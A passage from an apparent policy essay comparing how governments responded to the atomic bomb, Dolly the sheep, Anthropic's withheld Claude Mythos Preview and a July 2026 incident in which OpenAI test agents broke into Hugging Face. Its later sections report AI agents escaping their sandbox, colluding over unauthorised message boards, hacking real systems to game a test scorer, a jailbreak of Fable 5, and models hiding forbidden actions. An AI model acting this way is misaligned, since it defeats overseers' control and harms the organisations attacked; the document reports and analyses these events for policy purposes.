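The draft was still useful because, in Kingdon's terms, a proposal was ready when the policy window opened, and its opponents had something definite to amend or replace. In July the committee had agreed to call the new body the "Commission on Atomic Energy". Congress kept the idea of a commission in the 1946 Act, which created an Atomic Energy Commission, but put it under civilian control.

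The new commission did not take over until 1 January 1947, nearly seventeen months after Hiroshima. Until then, Groves's organisation kept running the plants and managing secrecy. Groves appointed a committee to propose declassification rules, and reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Many outside scientists thought this trivial, but *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), credits the project with handing over a well-organised procedure. The delay would have mattered much more without an existing organisation able to do the work.

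### The missing international plan

Nothing comparable was ready for foreign governments. Members of the Interim Committee generally favoured international agreements, and on 19 July Bush and Conant presented a tentative proposal for control through the United Nations. The committee put off discussing it until after the Potsdam Conference, when all the members could attend. The conference ended on 2 August, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima four days later.

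The United States did not present a plan to the United Nations until 14 June 1946, ten months after the announcement. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international agency to control and inspect atomic energy. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties, and no government could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had.

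The Americans would not give up their bombs before effective controls were in place, partly because they feared Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was demobilising, and the Soviet government would not give up its veto. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included Baruch's proposals, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The first Soviet atomic test followed in August 1949, near the early end of the Interim Committee's estimate that the American lead in production was three to ten years.

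The lack of an agreed plan in 1945 may not explain the failure of international control, because an earlier offer might have failed too. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. The stronger criticism is that American officials had known since 1944 that they would need a position on international control, and still had none by the time of Hiroshima.

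### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American government owned the bomb and could choose when to announce it. Wartime censorship kept the press quiet until then, and the government wrote the first public account. It had also obtained control of many of the patents and was securing supplies of uranium. By contrast, private companies build the leading AI systems and decide when to disclose what those systems can do. A government might have to explain a system it had learned about only that morning, while the company and its rivals published their own explanations. The public explanation was the part of the 1945 plan that depended least on anyone else's consent, and it would be harder to repeat with AI.

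Hiroshima also proved that the bomb was real, so a legislator who took it seriously in September 1945 ran no risk of looking foolish. A company announcing AGI could offer test results and demonstrations, but people have explained away impressive ones before.

Finally, the bomb was one device with one obvious purpose, and the Trinity test could only work or fail. AI's abilities are too uneven for that test to have an obvious equivalent. Congress admitted in the opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. Legislators could leave that question for later because it was secondary to the bomb, but the effect of AGI on society would be one of the first questions they had to answer.

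## Dolly the sheep, February 1997

The American government announced its own secret in 1945, but in 1997 it had to respond to somebody else's discovery, which it seems to have learned about from the press. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep, and the clone, Dolly, was born to a surrogate ewe on 5 July 1996. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Executive Summary* dates the revelation to 23 February 1997, when *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that the scientists were about to announce their success. Their paper, *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (1997), came out in *Nature* four days later. The disclosure gap was about seven and a half months.

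Wilmut's team had taken a cell from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, put its nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and transferred the resulting embryo to the surrogate. Scientists call this somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any body cell other than a sperm or an egg. *Human Cloning*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson and Williams, 2006), reports that it took 277 attempts to produce one lamb.

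Scientists had been researching nuclear transfer for more than forty years and had already cloned mammals from embryo cells. Wilmut's group published one such result in sheep in March 1996, and Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reports that it drew some heated coverage. But Dolly was cloned from an adult. People could now imagine someone cloning a living person, so this incremental advance became worldwide news.

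The American response began the next day. In his *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997), President Bill Clinton asked the Commission, a panel of outside experts, to review the legal and ethical issues and report within ninety days. On 4 March he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. The Commission delivered its report on 9 June, about two weeks late, and Clinton sent Congress a bill the same day.

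### Why the response was quick

The Commission already existed but was new. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *1996-1997 Annual Report* (1998) traces it to a proposal that federal research agencies made in late 1993. Clinton created it by executive order in October 1995, and it first met in October 1996, less than five months before the news about Dolly. After Clinton made his request, its eighteen members put aside their work on research subjects and genetic information, commissioned eight papers and met five times in three months.

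If the news had come two years earlier, Clinton would have had to assemble a panel first. Congress had tried to set up a similar committee in the late 1980s. Party leaders took almost a year to choose the twelve legislators who would appoint its members. The committee first met less than a week before its authorisation expired, and it closed in 1989 without issuing a report. Clinton might have moved faster, but his own Commission had taken three years from proposal to first meeting.

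He could also act without Congress, because he was directing his own agencies. His *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) filled gaps in existing rules. In 1994 he had told the National Institutes of Health (NIH) not to fund the creation of embryos for research, and Congress had since stopped the NIH's parent department from supporting certain embryo research. But these rules did not explicitly cover embryos made for implantation and did not apply to every agency.

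The order disrupted almost no research. In his *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997), Clinton said that as far as he knew no government-funded researcher was doing such work, and that the people his staff had called in the biotech industry seemed glad to join a moratorium. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* calls the funding bar largely symbolic because it did not apply to private money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, said that the order would reassure the public and give the Commission "time to think things through", both of which it could do without stopping any experiments.

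The feared use was also easy to name. In the letter that opens the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), its chairman, Harold Shapiro, explained that the Commission had considered only the use of Dolly's technique to create a child, and not research on embryos. The members still could not agree on all the ethical issues, but they agreed that the technique was unacceptably dangerous to the child, and on that basis they recommended a federal ban. They wanted the ban to include a sunset clause so that Congress would review it after three to five years. Clinton's bill provided for a review in the fifth year. According to notes from the White House's Domestic Policy Council, one reason was that opinion had already changed about artificial insemination, heart transplants and test-tube babies.

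Pat Mooney, who ran the campaign group RAFI (now ETC Group), complained that the Commission had avoided the hard ethical issues and reduced the debate to safety. He was largely right, but the Commission could hardly have reported in fifteen weeks without doing so. Congress then had to deal with the question the Commission had left out.

### Why no federal ban followed

Congress did not pass Clinton's bill. It returned to the subject after Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced on 7 January 1998 that he intended to clone a human being. Two Democratic senators, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, proposed a ten-year ban on cloning people. A Republican bill, sponsored by Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and others, would have permanently banned using cloning to make a human embryo, even for research.

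Trent Lott, the Republican leader, let Bond take his bill to the Senate floor without committee hearings, as the trade reporter Lisa Seachrist described. Feinstein began a filibuster. On 11 February, a motion to end it got 42 of the 60 votes it needed, with eleven Republicans voting against it.

Nobody defended human cloning in that morning's debate (Congressional Record, *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, 1998). Connie Mack, a Republican who had lost his parents and his brother to cancer, told his colleagues, "We are all against human cloning," and asked them to wait for hearings. Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, pointed out that the bill created criminal penalties without defining "embryo" or "somatic cell". He asked whether a single cell made by nuclear transfer counted as an embryo, and how the bill would treat therapies for mitochondrial defects.

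Bond's practical argument for the broader ban was that fertility clinics implant embryos routinely, so once laboratories held cloned embryos, nobody could make sure they stayed there. Many on his side also regarded an embryo as a human life, and a law that let laboratories clone embryos but never implant them would in effect require their destruction. Joel Brind, a biology professor whose letter Bond put in the record, called such a law "worse than no legislation at all". Opponents of the broader ban hoped that cloned embryos would one day yield replacement tissue that a patient's body would not reject. Mack counted 71 patient groups and scientific organisations that had written against the bill.

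Roughly, the two camps ranked the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of embryo research | Ban all human cloning | No law | Ban reproductive cloning only |
| Supporters of embryo research | Ban reproductive cloning only | No law | Ban all human cloning |

Both camps wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, but each preferred no law to the other's version and had enough power somewhere in the system to block it.

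The House of Representatives passed the full ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001, but the Senate never voted on it. NIH's *Cloning* counts twelve cloning bills in that Congress, seven covering only reproductive cloning and five also covering research. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, claimed without proof to have produced a cloned baby. Two months later the House passed the full ban again, after rejecting an amendment that would have banned only reproductive cloning, for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The Senate did not pass that bill either.

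In June 2007 the House defeated, by 213 to 204, a bill to ban only reproductive cloning. *The House Votes on Cloning* (Fry-Revere, 2007) recounts that the White House had threatened that morning to veto any bill that allowed cloning for research. SpaceDaily's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* quotes Dave Weldon, the Florida Republican behind the full ban, as saying that in this case "half a loaf is worse" than no loaf. Seed and Clonaid had each reopened the policy window, but Congress had reached the same deadlock both times and, ten years after Dolly, still had not banned human cloning.

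Clinton's order avoided the deadlock because it was only a holding measure, which people could accept even if they disagreed about what scientists may do with an embryo. It directed that "no Federal funds shall be allocated for cloning of human beings" but did not define cloning, and officials who were unsure what it covered could ask the White House. A law that could send scientists to prison had to specify exactly what it prohibited, and Congress could not write one without settling the disagreement about embryos.

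The holding measures also weakened the case for a law. Feinstein told the Senate that there was no need to rush, because scientists were observing a moratorium and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed jurisdiction. William Roth, a Republican, also cited the FDA. Johnson and Williams report that the agency acted on its claim in April 2001, when it investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, and that the laboratory closed soon afterwards. Nine states had also passed cloning laws by May 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Johnson and Williams list several claims of cloned pregnancies and births, none of them proven. The technique's low success rate may have done more than the rules to prevent cloned births.

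### Britain's licensing authority

Britain looked better prepared. It had set up a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, in August 1991. Researchers and clinics needed the Authority's permission to work with human embryos outside the body (Hogan Lovells, 2007). This rule covered private laboratories, whereas Clinton could only ask private laboratories in the United States to cooperate.

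But Parliament had written the Authority's powers in 1990 with older techniques in mind. The Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains the problem with two clauses. One banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but Wilmut's team had used an unfertilised egg. The other defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and nuclear transfer involves no fertilisation. Read literally, the 1990 Act neither banned using Dolly's technique in humans nor gave the Authority any power over the resulting embryos.

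Officials knew about the problem and thought they had dealt with it. They took legal advice, and a 1998 report by the Authority and a government advisory commission said ministers and the Authority were content that the Act applied, according to The Independent's *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules*. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged this reading in court, and in November 2001 a High Court judge agreed that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. Klotzko points out in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that the ruling removed both the basis for allowing research cloning and the means of preventing reproductive cloning.

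The government promised to legislate that week, BioWorld reported. The House of Commons was debating the bill by 29 November, and Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act before the end of the year. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". In 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's ruling on the definition. The judges thought that Parliament would certainly have included cloned embryos if it had known about the technique, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. The House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal's decision in 2003.

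The British ban was close to the partial ban that American legislators rejected in 2007. It passed in weeks, probably because Britain already had a system for regulating embryo research, so members of Parliament could vote against implantation without reopening the whole dispute. The government was also appealing against the ruling and could leave research cloning to the courts in the meantime. A British government can also usually count on a majority in the Commons, while no American sponsor of a cloning bill could count on one in both chambers of Congress.

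Parliament made the mistake in 1990 of defining embryos by how people made them, and scientists then found another way to make them. A law that defined AGI by how developers train it could fail in the same way, and the government might not find out until somebody went to court.

### How AI differs

Reproductive cloning was unusually easy to restrict, because only a few fertility doctors and a religious sect were openly trying to do it, and no established business depended on it. The biotechnology industry willingly joined Clinton's moratorium but lobbied hard against the 1998 Republican bill, which threatened research it valued. When the bill failed, the Biotechnology Industry Organization called the vote "a tremendous victory for biomedical research" in *Senate Votes Down Effort to Expedite Ban on Human Cloning* (1998). AI companies make their money from the kind of system a government might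 want to restrict after Day 0, so they would have a reason to resist even a holding measure.

There was also broad moral agreement. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter of the partial ban said during the 2007 debate that no member of Congress supported human reproductive cloning. Congress still failed to ban it. A law on AGI would probably be harder to pass, because several companies openly aim to build AGI and many people would welcome it.

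Dolly was a sheep, and people feared the cloning of humans, which nobody had yet done, so the Commission could reasonably write that "time is an ally". On Day 0, by contrast, the AI system would already exist, and its owner could be running more copies every week while an advisory panel met. A ban on federal funding would not affect a model that a private company had already trained.

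## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic did not present it as AGI, so the announcement was not Day 0. But governments had to respond to a system that a private company had already trained and that very few outsiders could try.

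### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, gives the early dates. Signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

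Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Some officials therefore probably knew about Mythos before the public did, though Anthropic gives no date for these tests.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and offers it to selected partners | 42 |
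| 9 June | Anthropic releases a newer model as Claude Fable 5 (public) and Claude Mythos 5 (restricted) | 105 |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both | 108 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 126 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | 127 |

The disclosure gap was 42 days, counted from the first internal use. The real gap was probably longer, because the model must have had much of its ability before staff received it. But it would have to be more than twice as long to reach three months, the low end of AI Futures Project's range. Anthropic's latest published risk report before the announcement covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model.

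Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos after seeing the test results, and no policy trigger led to the decision. Anthropic was explicit that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for dangerous models, did not require it to hold the model back. Another company with the same results could have chosen differently.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the partners' programme as giving defenders a head start. The partners, who included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, could use Mythos only for cybersecurity. Anthropic argued in the announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely. The software industry needed time to repair its products first.

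### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Most people had to take this on trust, because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Companies that announce a dangerous capability will often have this problem, since the evidence most likely to convince a doubtful legislator may also be the least safe to publish.

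The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of its tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

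The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Outsiders had confirmed that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models, though the simulation could not confirm Anthropic's count of flaws in real software.

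Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, published the week of the June release, reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. Releasing Mythos in April could still have done harm, since tests can miss differences that matter to attackers. But if the two models were roughly equal, Anthropic's decision kept these abilities off the market for about two months at most.

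### What governments did

The first official actions in Washington were about Mythos itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended a meeting on 17 April at the White House, which was seeking wider access to the model. By the end of the month, the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) attributes this to the *Wall Street Journal* and adds that the two sides had just begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to let the military use its software unconditionally.

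The reported objection was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies. Anthropic denied this in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026) and said it was discussing additional partners with the government. Officials who wanted the model for their own agencies might well have worried about sharing it, but the reports do not establish this motive.

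The next response was an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which almost failed. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign it the following afternoon (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft asked companies to share new models with the government up to 90 days before release, and imposed no penalties or licences. According to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the White House with Silicon Valley's objections hours before the ceremony. Trump did not sign, and said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

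He signed a version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with officials. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

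The order never mentions Mythos or Anthropic, but the circumstantial evidence for a link is good. Both the order and Project Glasswing provide for trusted partners to get early access so that they can repair software. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, which means the work began around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. A speaker on a podcast, CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026), went further and gave the opinion that Mythos had single-handedly caused the administration to change its AI policy. The order itself gives only a general reason, that advanced AI raises new national security considerations.

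The British response was more modest. The AI Security Institute published its test of the model and told organisations to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep proper logs. This advice would have been sensible even if Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released a new model on 9 June. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of it. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

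Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, including Americans.

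According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

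Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. But Anthropic's claim was specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

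The Amazon report was therefore the immediate cause of the suspension. Nothing in these accounts ties the directive directly to the April announcement, but an indirect connection is plausible. Anthropic had said publicly in April that hacking ability at this level was too dangerous to release, which gave officials a reason to react strongly when they heard that the safeguards on a newer and more capable model had failed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

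The administration took eight weeks to produce a voluntary scheme but three days to stop a product already on sale. It could move quickly in June because it used an existing power, as Clinton did after Dolly. But Clinton's order stopped almost no research, whereas the directive took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Export controls also fitted the problem badly, because they distinguish foreigners from Americans, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

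Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests that such ad hoc swings strengthen the case for a more stable system of regulation. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

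Afterwards, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Governments could use such a scale to decide in advance when they would step in, though the companies drafting it make the products it would be used to judge.

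### The argument against secrecy

Anthropic chose to announce Mythos. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project essay on training AGI in secret, fears that the developers of AGI will keep it secret. He argues that even a few months of secrecy could be disastrous, because only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was "aligned", meaning it had the goals and limits its makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously.

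Some faults in an AI system are easy to find and repair, but a badly misaligned system might try to hide the fault. If the system were more capable than its makers and had access to everything in the company, one such fault could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce at least a few of them.

He also worries that if the AI does exactly what it is told, the few people in charge could use it to take over the government. They might also be tempted to use it for smaller ends, such as asking how to avoid standing trial for earlier reckless decisions.

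In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, the public learns about the leading company's most dangerous system when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo about signs that the system is misaligned. The government responds to the outcry by increasing its oversight of the company. A leak like this would be a worse start for policy than the Mythos announcement was, because officials would have to decide what to do while the company was still disputing what the memo meant.

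Companies have serious reasons to hold back a powerful model. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that if anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos, attackers would have had zero-days for essentially all the world's software. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run it without the company's safeguards. Announcing the model might also make rivals race harder.

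Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to be able to study them, but he doesn't want companies to publish their weights. Under his proposal, once a model reached a certain score, its developer would publish its best internal results and its reasons for thinking the model safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company was using internally. He admits that this would give some dangerous people information sooner, but thinks the benefit of having 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower looking for problems outweighs that risk.

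He used to believe that openness would make the race worse. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out about AGI through spying even if the American public doesn't. This argument is stronger for China than for other American companies, which probably can't spy on each other as well as a state can. A detailed disclosure might show those companies which line of research had worked and help them raise money to pursue it.

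The Mythos case gives Kokotajlo some support. Anthropic admitted that, late in its evaluation, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its methods for monitoring the model's reasoning too much. It had also seen rare cases of its models taking clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, apparently trying to hide them. Anthropic found and published these problems itself, but for six weeks hardly anyone else could look for them.

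However, the gap was shorter than his estimate, outsiders had tested the model before the announcement, and Anthropic withheld the model but did not hide its existence. But Anthropic needed other companies to know about Mythos so they could use it to repair their software. A company using AGI mainly to speed up its own research would have no such reason to tell anyone.

Companies can also reveal an unreleased model by publishing its work, as OpenAI did with mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and publishing a proof does not help attackers the way publishing a software flaw does. A correct proof of a hard new result is therefore better public evidence of ability than a test score that only the company can verify. But a government cannot learn from the proof alone how long the company has had the model, how many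 attempts failed, or what else the model can do.

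## The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Three months after Anthropic told the public about Mythos, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic had chosen when to reveal Mythos, but OpenAI had less choice because Hugging Face published the news first. OpenAI did not present these agents as AGI, so this was not Day 0 either. But the breach shows how an accident could reveal a powerful AI system that its developer had never announced.

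### From the attack to the explanation

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and data. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their normal safeguards switched off. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials, on OpenAI's own systems.

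Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but not which model it was or who was running it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its network on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

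For five days, the public knew what an AI system had done but not whose system it was. People learned at once who was responsible for the atomic bomb, Dolly and Mythos, but after an accident they may not, and a government might blame a foreign state for an attack that a domestic company had caused by mistake. In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the broadcaster KQED, Hamza Chaudhry of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack on purpose, it would probably count as cyber-espionage and could end in an indictment or sanctions. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, which might help if either wrongly blamed the other.

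OpenAI's first explanation was also wrong about the agents' motive. On 21 July it said they had broken in to get the answers to their hacking test. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the attackers already had a way to get the answers. They broke into Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

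The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up the work, and sometimes risked failing their own tests to help the group. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, was one of the investigators. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had been fundamentally mistaken at first in assuming that a few agents had escaped separately.

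A legislator who began drafting a bill on 22 July would have made the same mistake as Cotra. The bill might usefully have required stronger barriers between AI systems and the internet, but it would probably have ignored unauthorised cooperation between agents. The public did not get a reasonably full account until 36 days after OpenAI's admission. Governments could likewise have to act on the first account of Day 0 while investigators are still correcting it.

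### How long people went without knowing

The disclosure gap was ten days, counted from the start of the attack to OpenAI's admission, but OpenAI had evidence of trouble much earlier. In late May, about eight weeks before the admission, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff decided they didn't need to stop the test.

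In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that the leaders of its security response in early July had not known about the message board or understood how much the agents were communicating. They fixed some of the flaws and let testing resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Some employees had seen the signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand them. The second of the four events described earlier, when the makers know what their system can do, therefore had no single date here. A law requiring companies to report a capability as soon as they "know" about it would have to specify whose knowledge counts.

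The gap was much longer in the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. These dates do not show how much of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it. The remedy for the first would be better monitoring, and the remedy for the second would be a legal deadline for reporting.

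Australian officials learned of the Medicare access seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, even though the Medicare access happened first. The most likely reason is that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published what it knew. OpenAI might have admitted its role anyway, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. When a victim doesn't notice an incident, the public depends on the developer to find and disclose it.

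There may have been many such incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had refused to give investigators full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Only 27 of those cases were public, according to an NBC News report cited in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but OpenAI itself said in October that it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). That number is compatible with the more than 80 incidents alleged, because one incident can affect several organisations.

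California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but the breach did not trigger it. According to KQED, the law covered only incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and it excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The publicity did bring out other cases. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A company probably finds it easier to admit this once a competitor has admitted something worse, just as people in Granovetter's model join a riot once enough others have. The companies may also have checked their records more carefully after seeing what OpenAI had missed.

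### What followed, and what was already under way

Officials did a great deal about AI in the five months after the breach, but some of that work had started earlier. Counting everything after 21 July as a response would exaggerate the breach's effect.

| Response | Date (2026) | Under way before 21 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI bill in the House of Representatives | By early June | Yes |
| Illinois law on AI audits | Signed 6 July | Yes |
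| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Reported in September | Reportedly yes |
| Demand for answers from 15 states | 3 August | No |
| Alabama subpoena | 24 August | No |
| OpenAI's first pauses | July and August | No, though they had another cause too |
| Questions from senators of both parties | By 11 September | No |
| OpenAI's second pause | September, ended 1 October | No |
| White House Accord | 29 September | In part |
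| California lawsuit | 16 November | No |

The events in the first three rows would probably have happened even if the agents had never escaped. The governor of Illinois signed the audit law five days before the attack. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* was circulating more than a month before the attack and already covered catastrophic risks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reportedly opened its inquiry before OpenAI admitted its role. The breach may still have given the FTC more to investigate and the bill's sponsors a better argument.

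The states' response is easier to trace to the breach. Thirteen days after OpenAI's admission, 15 states demanded an explanation for what they called its "complete lack of oversight and transparency" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). One of them, Alabama, then issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In Washington, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 10 September 2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) connects the senators' questions with growing concern that AI could escape human control.

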